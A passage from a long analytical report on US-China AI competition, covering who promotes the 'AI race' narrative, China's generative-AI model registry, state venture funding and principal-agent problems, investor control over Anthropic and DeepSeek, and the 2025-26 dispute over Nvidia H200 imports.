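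These beliefs can be consistent, however, because someone may prefer a joint slowdown over racing, and racing over slowing down alone. Both states in the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues' model have this ranking. Amodei, who has called for slower development and for tighter controls on chips to China, could have it too. An analyst who quoted only one of these calls would get his position wrong.

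### Who tells the story of a race with China

Several groups of researchers have asked who promotes the idea of an AI race and what they hope to gain. The fullest account is a Transformer article that draws on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and the article's author. They find that American fear of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 plan, and that companies soon started using that fear to argue against regulation.

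In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that limits on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A photographer captured his notes for a congressional hearing that year, in which his prepared reply to any proposal to break up Facebook was that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites the notes in a study of how lobbyists used the AI race to argue against antitrust and privacy laws. In 2021, 12 former defence and intelligence officials made a similar case against antitrust bills. Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to.

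More recent campaigns have the same structure. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". By Transformer's count, OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including one to make it easier to train AI on copyrighted work. Lobbyists also invoked China to argue that Congress should block states from passing their own AI laws, according to Lawfare. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries.

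The story of an AI race can bring in money as well as block laws. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of an AGI race turns AI developers into strategic assets and justifies projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the combination of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI firms.

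Some of the people who tell the story have been both officials and investors. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Sacks has invested in Palantir, a defence software company. Jacob Helberg, whom Transformer lists as an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and later became an under secretary of state. People like these are hard to place in a model of the United States that treats "the state" and "investors" as separate actors, because they belong to both.

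In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the narrative of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was constructed and promoted almost entirely by US-associated actors. This is plausible for that narrative, which has no equivalent in the three Chinese plans. The same claim about technological rivalry in general would be wrong, since Chinese officials were writing about first-mover advantage in 2017.

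Companies may also have amplified a fear that officials already had. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that state actors and policy commentators largely drive that narrative because they regard AI as a matter of national security. Critics in the same literature say the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests. These views can both be true, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about Chinese AI before any company sold it a product to address the problem.

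The story also affects arguments within China. In July 2025, just as the American plan came out, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules, Transformer reports. A slogan meant for American voters may thus have weakened the Chinese officials and scholars most likely to support an agreement.

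### When a useful claim may still be true

A motive for making a claim isn't evidence that the claim is false. Drug companies profit from saying their drugs work, and many of those drugs do work. Transformer accepts that some promoters of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

Belief and profit can be hard to separate as motives because a sincere believer would often make the same investments as a cynic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake in the race to AGI. He then started a hedge fund, which now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Someone who truly expected AGI within a few years would want to own those things, though a cynic might call the essay an advertisement. Amodei argues that democracies must outmatch autocracies militarily, and Anthropic supplies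 AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. Current Affairs criticises Amodei for this, but both his belief and the revenue are reasons to supply them.

Doubts about the race also serve some people's interests. If China isn't close to AGI or isn't trying to build it, there is less reason to stop Nvidia from selling chips there. Beijing benefits if foreigners see its AI programme as a peaceful effort to help factories and hospitals. Rejecting claims because they serve someone's interests would therefore mean rejecting both the claim that there is a race and the case against it.

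In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, responded to calls for breaking up American technology companies by saying that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones. This implied that Beijing would leave its technology giants alone while Washington weakened its own. Over the next two years, Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. Sandberg may have been sincere, but her argument depended on a forecast of Chinese policy that turned out to be wrong.

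The New Yorker later reported that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI could match it only with billions of dollars of public money. One of the officials decided that this was a sales pitch. Eight years later, The Wire China still found no sign of such a project. A secret project could have escaped notice, but Altman's claim needed evidence, and the official evidently didn't think he had provided it.

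### What statements can show

People choose their words to suit their audience. Chinese central officials write plans for subordinates, who read them to learn which projects Beijing will support. Founders give interviews partly to attract researchers, who may prefer building AGI to improving advertisements, and investors, who may pay more for a share of something enormous. Lobbyists talk to legislators, who respond to threats to national security. Anthropic's pitch to investors included a forecast that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, which a company might hesitate to tell its regulator.

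Zuckerberg's public stance on China changed with his audience. In 2016, while Facebook was trying to win over the Chinese government, he went for a well-publicised jog through Tiananmen Square. In 2018, he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. These acts show that he wanted access to the Chinese market and, later, less regulation at home, but they are weak evidence of what he thought of China.

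A statement is good evidence that someone has a goal if people without that goal would be unlikely to say it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a founder wants AGI. If 90% of founders who want AGI would say so to recruits, and 80% of those who don't would say it too, hearing the founder say it raises the chance to only 53%. If the founder instead turns down a profitable contract to keep researchers working on AGI, and 60% of founders who want AGI would do that but only 10% of those who don't, the chance rises from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a costly act can be much stronger evidence than a statement.

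By this standard, most statements about the race are not very informative. Nvidia would oppose export controls whatever it believed about China, because it sells chips. Amodei's support for them is a little more informative, since it may annoy a supplier, but the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Calling for every lab to slow down takes less sacrifice than slowing down alone. An official's remark that AGI is a distraction is more informative if it contradicts the government's policy than if it matches it.

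Some statements do carry a risk or involve a concession. The State Council set adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 and named an agency to coordinate the work, so officials can publicly fail to meet them. That makes the targets better evidence of priorities than a promise to "explore" AGI, although "use of smart devices" is vague enough for officials to claim success with little to support it. The internet regulator's retreat in July 2023 is stronger evidence. The regulator had publicly asked for strict control and then accepted less, which shows both that growth mattered to Chinese leaders that year and that companies and scholars could influence the result.

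Statements against a speaker's own interests also deserve extra weight. Transformer names the foundation now called Coefficient Giving among the funders of the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's China policy, and discloses that this foundation is also its own main funder. Someone writing only to protect Transformer's backers would have left that out.

The 2025 initiative doesn't mention AGI, but this is only weak evidence against a small or secret effort, because the initiative was a public order to every province and ministry and a government wouldn't announce a secret programme there. The omission is better evidence against a national mobilisation, because local governments and companies can't pursue a goal that nobody has told them about. A state-led attempt to build AGI at scale would also require computing power that is now spread among many owners. Transformer finds no concerted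 move by the Chinese government to centralise it, and such a move would be much harder to hide than an unpublished goal.

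## What company filings and investment records show

Since 2023, companies in China have had to file generative AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. Officials set up this registry to monitor AI's effects on public discourse and social stability, but it also shows who builds AI in China, where, and what they sell. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of the registry's records, up to November 2025, and concluded that they don't fit the picture of a country united behind a central plan to reach AGI.

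### What companies register

Qian used two of the registry's lists. The first covers models that companies trained themselves, open models they adapted, and other people's models they built services on. The second covers functions that generate text, images, video or audio, so it gives a closer view of what the leading developers offer.

Private companies have dominated the first list since 2023. They include Alibaba, the education company TAL and Tesla. State bodies have become more active but remain well behind. Inspur, a state-owned IT group, has seven models, and the telecom operators China Telecom and China Mobile have five and three. Most universities that file build specialised models, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers. The State Council wants AI in every sector, but public hospitals have deployed only five medical assistants and state-controlled banks only seven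 customer service bots.

The leading developers' products also differ. DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose founders want AGI, concentrate on general-purpose text models, but Qian finds that most of the others build for particular markets. Alibaba's filings lean towards online shopping and Tencent's towards entertainment. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all offer virtual humans that can host shopping broadcasts. The startup 01.AI has moved from consumer products to building AI into other companies' work, mostly with DeepSeek's models.

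Four competing lines of virtual shopping hosts are only weak evidence against a unified national race to AGI. A country in such a race would have little use for them, but a company's products show little about what its researchers are working on. Google sells advertising and also builds frontier models, and Alibaba could likewise fund AGI research by selling shopping tools.

The registry also leaves out much of the work that matters most in a race. It lists families of models instead of versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, which counts the same as CivilGPT's. Labs competed in 2025 mostly by releasing new versions, which left almost no trace in the registry. It excludes military research, companies' internal systems and overseas operations. The filings are good evidence that private firms supply most of the AI that the Chinese public can use, but they couldn't reveal a secret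 state project or show how much computing power a company devotes to AGI.

Five provincial-level regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for more than 80% of the activity in the registry. They have more money and talent than most of China, and their local governments pay companies to file. Dozens of cities in these regions offer 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. By comparison, the startup MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 to rent the computing power that trained its M1 model.

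At those prices, a reward can pay for a large part of a model or persuade a company to register it in a different city. Local officials then cite the number of filings as a measure of innovation. Qian warns against this because companies may have filed some models mainly for the money. The rewards also make it harder to separate private from state activity, since a private company that files to collect one is partly doing what a local government paid it to do.

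### Price wars and provincial rivalry

In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days (Lin 2026, *Forged in a Knife Fight*). Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% cut for its V4-Pro model. Chinese commentators use the word "involution" for this pattern, in which companies compete harder and harder while profits disappear. Labs also offer millions to each other's researchers. More than thirty provincial governments back rival AI companies, sometimes in each other's territory. Anhui's AI plan gives competition between regions as the reason for its investments, not national security or Beijing's directives.

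Price wars don't necessarily hurt the country. A 99% price cut transfers money from AI companies to their customers, and cheap AI helps more people and businesses adopt it, which Beijing's plans emphasise. But the cut also leaves labs with less to spend on research. China's leaders evidently decided that competition had gone too far, because in 2025 they began a campaign urging industries from electric vehicles to AI to compete on quality instead of price.

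That campaign makes it easier to apply Fearon's test of whether internal division makes policy worse, because the central government has said what it wants. DeepSeek's price cut a year later suggests that the government hasn't fully achieved its goal, although a lab can also cut prices because its costs have fallen.

### Who pays for Chinese startups

Private firms may file most of the models, but the state increasingly funds new firms. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital investment in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Venture funds invest in young companies with money from outside investors, called limited partners, who leave the choice of companies to the fund's manager. In 2024, state-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money from limited partners.

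No single government planned this shift. The US government restricted American investment in Chinese AI and threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Chinese regulators restricted the investment products that had been the largest source of private domestic money, and their 2021 crackdown on technology companies did further damage. The 82% figure also comes from a year in which venture fundraising was near its lowest level in a decade. If the state had supplied half of the money and private contributions then fell by 78%, the state's share would have risen to 82% without any increase in state funding.

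The state also put in money through government guidance funds. In January 2025, days after the US tightened its chip controls, two Chinese ministries set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Less than a year later, the economic planning agency and the finance ministry launched a venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion).

Estimates of the total size of guidance funds variously measure fundraising targets, committed capital and money invested. Wei, Ang and Jia, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, counted 1,849 funds by 2021 with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion). Only 26% had reached their targets, and only about a third had made any investment. Wang puts the capital committed over two decades at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government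 as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that the funds invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023, 23% of it in AI companies.

That 23% comes to about $210 billion, but much of it was unrelated to frontier models. Beraja and colleagues identified 1.4 million AI companies from official registration records, while Lin counts 5,100 Chinese AI firms.

### From a ministry to a startup

Ministries rarely hand this money straight to a company. By Beraja and colleagues' count, 73% of it passed through intermediate funds, and they had to follow it down four layers to trace more than 90% of the investments to particular companies. A typical route has five steps:

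1. Central ministries set up a national fund with money from the budget, state-owned companies and state banks.
2. The national fund invests in regional funds. The 100 billion yuan venture fund has three, for the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta and the southern coast around Hong Kong.
3. The regional funds place money with venture capital managers, who may be private or state-owned and who bring in other investors.
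4. The managers choose companies and buy shares in them.
5. The managers sell the shares when a company lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer, and the proceeds go back up the chain.

Officials delegate because private managers are better at picking companies, and because each layer can attract other people's money. But delegation creates a principal-agent problem, which is a gap between what the actor giving orders or money wants and what the actor receiving them does. Jo's model had one such gap, between the ministry and the lab, while a guidance fund can have one at every layer. According to Wei and colleagues, the central government's geopolitical ambitions, local leaders' career incentives and private investors' interest in profit all affect how the funds work.

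Local governments, for instance, want their money invested locally. Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025), a legal guide, notes that government guidance funds typically require the funds they back to invest in designated local areas. In Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)* (2025), Jin Yuhang, the head of a Sichuan venture firm, complained of having become "the Minister of Investment Promotion".

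Small losses of control can add up. If a ministry's money changed hands four times and each recipient used 80% of it as the previous holder intended, only about 41% would serve the ministry's purpose. The real share could be much higher because goals often overlap. For example, a new chip factory might please the ministry, a mayor and a fund manager.

The central government does seem to get investment in the industries it asks for. Wei and colleagues found that guidance funds invested predominantly in the state's priority sectors, such as telecommunications and computers. A ministry can easily check which industry a company belongs to, but it can't easily check whether a manager turned down a promising lab because the lab would take too long to make money.

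### How a 20-year horizon shrinks

Guidance funds nominally have horizons of 15 to 20 years, but Wang finds that these are usually much shorter in practice because of how the funds delegate decisions. Wei and colleagues count turnover among local leaders as one reason that funds fall short of their goals. Private managers profit only when they sell, and auditors may question state investors about losses long before a slow project has had time to succeed.

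Buyback clauses add a deadline to these pressures. Startups in many countries agree to repay investors, with a premium, if they fail to list on a stock exchange by a certain date. In China the founders often have to pay personally, according to Reuters' *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights* (2024). Investors seldom used these clauses before the pandemic, but then regulators tightened their scrutiny of new listings and many companies missed their deadlines. Exits through buybacks nearly tripled to 641 in 2023 and rose by another 68% in the first nine months of 2024. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) reports that over 90% of the resulting lawsuits name individual entrepreneurs, many of whom end up on a national credit blacklist.

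State funds use the clauses too. A director at a state-owned investment group told Reuters that investors often include them only to avoid liability, because state funds face so many audits and inspections. So although some officials ask for patient investment, audits and inspections by others make it risky.

The deadline for returning money can change which company an investor chooses, as in this invented example. A research lab has a 30% chance of returning ten times the investment after 12 years, and a company that makes AI software for shops has an 80% chance of doubling it after five years. Discounted at 5% a year, the lab's expected return is 1.67 times the investment and the software company's is 1.25 times, so a ministry that can wait 20 years should choose the lab. A manager who must return the money within seven years will choose the software company, because the lab won't have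 paid anything by then.

The manager could still choose the lab if someone else would buy the stake at a fair price in year seven. A fund's horizon therefore depends on whether it can sell its stakes as well as on how long its investors will wait. When Chinese regulators slowed new listings, they shortened the horizons of funds that other officials had designed to last for decades.

Beijing has tried to fix this. The Politburo made "patient capital" a directive in April 2024, according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. New guidelines in early 2025 relaxed the requirement to invest locally and called for funds to tolerate some losses. But buyback disputes were still mounting in February 2026, according to Caixin's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying*. South China Morning Post's *Top Chinese political journal calls for patient capital amid AI investment frenzy* describes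 a July 2026 article that still called for "appropriately matched investment horizons". Changing what auditors punish and managers expect takes the central government much longer than rewriting its funds' rules.

### How private firms can build what the state pays for

The filings show private companies building most of China's public AI products, while the funding records show the state supplying most new venture money. Both can be true partly because a private company can have state shareholders. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, studied corporate constitutions, contracts and policy documents and found that the state typically holds minority stakes in AI firms. It can influence strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the business from day to day. They acknowledge that public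 documents can't capture every channel of state influence.

The 82% figure also covers only new money for funds that mostly back young companies. China's largest technology firms pay for AI largely out of their own earnings and borrowing. Alibaba and Tencent spent 120 billion yuan on capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, and 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) estimates that at least 80% of this was directly related to AI. They spent another 132 billion in the third quarter, according to figures in City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. If 80% of that was also for AI, the two companies spent more on AI in six months than the combined size of the two national funds set up in 2025.

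State money and model developers are also partly in different places. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds were spread more evenly across China than private funds, with a larger presence in poorer inland regions. The filings come mostly from five rich regions on or near the coast. RAND credits private technology firms with most of the growth in Chinese AI. It treats state support as a supplement that is sometimes wasteful, as when officials allocate scarce AI chips inefficiently.

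The state can still steer private money without buying control. Among AI companies that received both government and private venture funding, 71% got government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in a company directly than when its money had come through other funds. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors respond more to the government's choice of company than to its money. If so, each layer of funds between the government and a company weakens the signal to private investors as well as the government's control.

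The AI companies that government funds chose had produced less software before the investment than those the private funds chose, but their software output later grew faster. This suggests that the government funds don't simply waste money, though it doesn't show whether they helped the companies or were good at finding ones that would have grown anyway.

DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in June 2026, is a good test of whether state money brings state control. The National AI Industry Investment Fund invested about $150 million of the more than $7.4 billion raised, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Shortly before the round closed, Lin had reported that the fund would lead it and saw this as a sign that the state was drawing DeepSeek in. Liang Wenfeng invested about $3 billion and kept control. Most of the other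 backers had to put their money into a partnership that he manages and leave it there for five years, whereas other founders promise to repay their investors by a deadline.

The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the national fund invested directly and is the only new outside investor with voting rights. At a valuation of $50 billion, the fund's $150 million would buy about 0.3% of DeepSeek, so its votes alone can't decide anything. But the government can block a company's decisions without votes. It halted Ant's stock market listing through its regulators, and in April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus.

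### The scale of American spending

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That is about as much as Chinese government funds invested in AI companies over a decade. The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, up from the $650 billion they announced earlier.

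Chinese companies spend far less. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested about $19 billion in the second quarter, according to estimates by the investment bank Jefferies in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). Fitzgerald's figures imply about $172 billion for the four American companies in the same quarter, or nine times as much. ByteDance doesn't publish its accounts, but if it spent as much as Tencent, the American total would be about six times the Chinese one. The three Chinese companies spent more than twice as much that quarter as a year earlier. Over the previous four quarters, however, spending grew by 30% at Chinese cloud companies and by 76% at American ones.

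The largest American companies can no longer pay for all of this out of what they earn. According to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, these four and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their most recent quarter than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its own spending. The others drew on reserves or raised money. Companies have to care more about what investors think as they rely more on new money.

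Investors became much less enthusiastic in the autumn of 2026. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter reports, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In a Bank of America survey that November, only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. About half expected at least one of the large data centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months.

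The four companies' spending forecasts for 2026 hardly changed between July and October. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because other firms delivered capacity late. Much of the fall in share prices came later, so budgets for 2027 will be a better test of whether shareholders can slow the spending.

Alibaba has come under the same pressure. When it reported its quarterly results in November 2026, its shares had fallen by about 40% that year and it had spent 34 billion yuan more in the quarter than it took in, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. In September it had announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, but two months later its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower both that target and its capital spending, as HK01's *阿里ADR早段升3.6% 季度資本性支出飆六成* reports. Shortages of chips may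 also have played a part. But Alibaba's managers told investors when to expect positive cash flow again, and a model in which Beijing sets the pace would leave out shareholders' worries.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record. It raised another $26 billion in a private sale, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, even though the wider market was falling. City News Service reports that the price fell below $83 in the days after the debut.

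Anthropic's main hardware and data centre suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, led the private sale (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026). Anthropic plans to spend $900 billion on computing infrastructure by 2045, so some of the suppliers' money will presumably come back to them as orders.

Before the offering, The Information reported that Anthropic was preparing shares with extra votes for its founders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. The prospectus confirmed the plan. Founder LLC, which seven co-founders own, holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They decide by majority how to vote it, so any four can outvote all other shareholders, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.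 Each founder's own shares carry another 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Voting together, the seven would have about 61%.

Anthropic's founders share control with an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors. It can remove those directors but can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Insiders also have some influence over the board, because the trust's power exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

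In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. When the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The voting arrangements make it easier to resist business pressure than political pressure, because shareholders can't outvote the founders. They don't protect the company from a government order or a supplier that withholds chips.

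### What investors can control

The table compares the powers that investors get for their money.

| Investors | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders in large technology companies | Sell, which makes it harder for the company to raise money by issuing shares | Cancel a particular AI project |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | Sell, or vote with 49.9% of general votes at most | Outvote the founders or choose most directors |
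| DeepSeek's private backers | Share in its profits | Vote, or leave within five years |
| China's national AI fund, as a DeepSeek investor | Vote with a stake of about 0.3% | Decide anything by its votes alone |
| Local governments that back Chinese venture funds | Set rules on where and in which industries managers invest | Easily tell which investments a manager turned down |
| Chinese venture investors with buyback rights | Demand repayment if a startup misses its listing deadline | Recover money that the founder doesn't have |

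In a forecasting model with several actors, the money an investor supplies is a poor measure of its capability. Using it would exaggerate the Chinese state's influence over startups, because private managers often choose the companies, and the managers' deadlines affect what those companies build. It would also give Anthropic's new shareholders, who supplied $81 billion, far more influence than they have. And it would give Beijing almost no influence over DeepSeek, where Beijing's power comes mostly from its regulators.

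## Two Chinese disputes over chips and a company sale

Outsiders can best see the power of Chinese regulators when a company wants something the regulators would rather refuse. Two such disputes began in December 2025. In one, large technology firms wanted to import Nvidia's H200 chip while officials were trying to build up Chinese chipmakers. In the other, the founders of the startup Manus sold it to the American company Meta, and officials then opposed the sale.

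Both disputes allow a rough test of the two models. The predictions below are reconstructions, and it is easier to make a model look good after the outcome is known. The predictions use only goals that the actors had made fairly clear by December 2025.

### What the models predict about the H200

The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, but Chinese companies want it for training AI models, which domestic chips do less well than inference (running finished models). The US government had banned its export to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales in return for a 25% cut, partly in the hope of keeping Chinese companies reliant on American technology. An analyst who heard this news could have made several forecasts:

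- If China is a single actor racing to AGI, it buys as many chips as Washington permits, as fast as it can.
- If China is a single actor whose goal is self-reliance, it buys none.
- If China is a single actor that wants both, it buys a limited number for work that domestic chips can't do, and changes the number as its shortage of computing power grows or shrinks.
- If China is several actors, AI companies ask for far more chips than regulators want to admit, regulators attach conditions that help domestic chipmakers, and some buyers look for ways around them. The number of chips that arrive depends on how easily regulators can overrule the companies.

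### A year of waiting for chips

Chinese officials held emergency meetings after Trump's announcement and discussed making companies buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Nvidia hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips before the Lunar New Year. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the economic planning agency and the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they would need and what for. Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately told Nvidia they were interested in more than 200,000.

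Reports of China's position on buying Nvidia's H200 chips changed almost weekly in January 2026. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reported on 7 January that officials had told companies to stop buying for the time being. A day later it relayed a Bloomberg report that China would approve commercial purchases within the quarter but still exclude the army, government agencies, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure. By 13 January officials were telling some companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research labs. Later that month, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit said regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare orders, on the understanding that they would also buy some domestic chips.

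That approval let the companies discuss quantities but not import anything. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H200 had brought in no revenue from China, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By then Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers.

Officials relented somewhat in July, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total for all companies might be under 200,000, fewer than half the chips that Alibaba and ByteDance alone had wanted.

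ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by mid-August, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The planning agency was deciding on each purchase separately. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Chinese regulators wanted most of them kept off the mainland. They pointed buyers to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

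On 17 November, during a political row in Washington over Nvidia's business in China, Kress announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper family, which includes the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that Kress gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, still argued to American lawmakers in early December that the company should be able to sell to China. But each side's last known position blocks the trade, since officials in Beijing hadn't approved large imports and Nvidia had stopped supplying the chips. China's state-backed Global Times responded to the row by calling for more self-reliance, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*.

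### Why the reports seem to conflict

For a Chinese company to use an Nvidia H200 chip on the mainland, the US government must license the export, the Chinese government must permit the import, Nvidia must sell the chip, and someone must carry it across the border. Reports that seem contradictory often describe different steps.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington licensed for Chinese companies | Nearly 900,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
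| H200s that Beijing might permit | Perhaps under 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China | $2.4 billion | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| H200s that reached large internet companies | About 10,000 each for several companies | Early November 2026 |

The licensing figure covers only what Washington allowed. It comes from data that a congressional committee released, as Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains.

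Sales also grew during the year. Nvidia still had no H200 revenue from China in May. In August, Kress told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200 shipments to customers based in China had made up less than 1% of the quarter's $89 billion in data centre revenue, or under $890 million. The next quarter's figure was $2.4 billion, but it includes other Hopper products, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* (2026).

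A chip sold to a Chinese customer isn't necessarily on the mainland either. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, or eight batches of 10,000. If fewer than eight companies received a batch, some of the chips Nvidia sold probably went to Hong Kong or elsewhere. Much of the Hong Kong stock may not have been sold, since Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s in August.

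### Scoring the H200 forecasts

The forecast of a country that puts AGI above every other goal fails badly. Washington licensed hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but Chinese officials kept most of the H200s out even though Chinese labs were short of computing power. ByteDance received 10,000, about 5% of the number it had wanted. Officials did cite cybersecurity, and a government that put AGI first could still have refused chips it believed were bugged, but it would hardly have let those 10,000 in.

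Self-reliance alone predicts events well until July but not afterwards, because officials began to let chips in. The terms they set fit a government with two goals much better. CNA reports that officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to favour Chinese processors for inference. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who called the arrangement a "middle-ground solution" that would temporarily ease the shortage and give domestic chipmakers time to improve. The same goals can account for the changes in January. The Decoder suggests that officials deliberately left their instructions vague so that they could loosen them if Chinese models fell too far behind.

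But if we don't specify how much weight the government gave each of its two goals, they are consistent with its letting in any number of chips from zero to a million. To make a real forecast, an analyst would have had to say in December 2025 how severe the shortage must be before officials let the chips in.

A model with several actors better explains what the companies did. By late October, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. CNA's sources said small quantities of the chips had come in through intermediaries and indirect routes. A single actor that had decided to limit its imports wouldn't pay people to get around its own limit. The high prices show that some buyers valued another chip far more than officials did, since officials were keeping 600,000 of them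 in Hong Kong.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also looked for substitutes, ordering more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that the government had signalled it might allow some companies to buy the card. In 2025 China's internet regulator had told companies to cancel orders for a similar card. Officials had apparently become more willing to admit foreign chips as the shortage grew. This change can be explained by modelling China either as one actor or as many.

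### Divided interests or two goals

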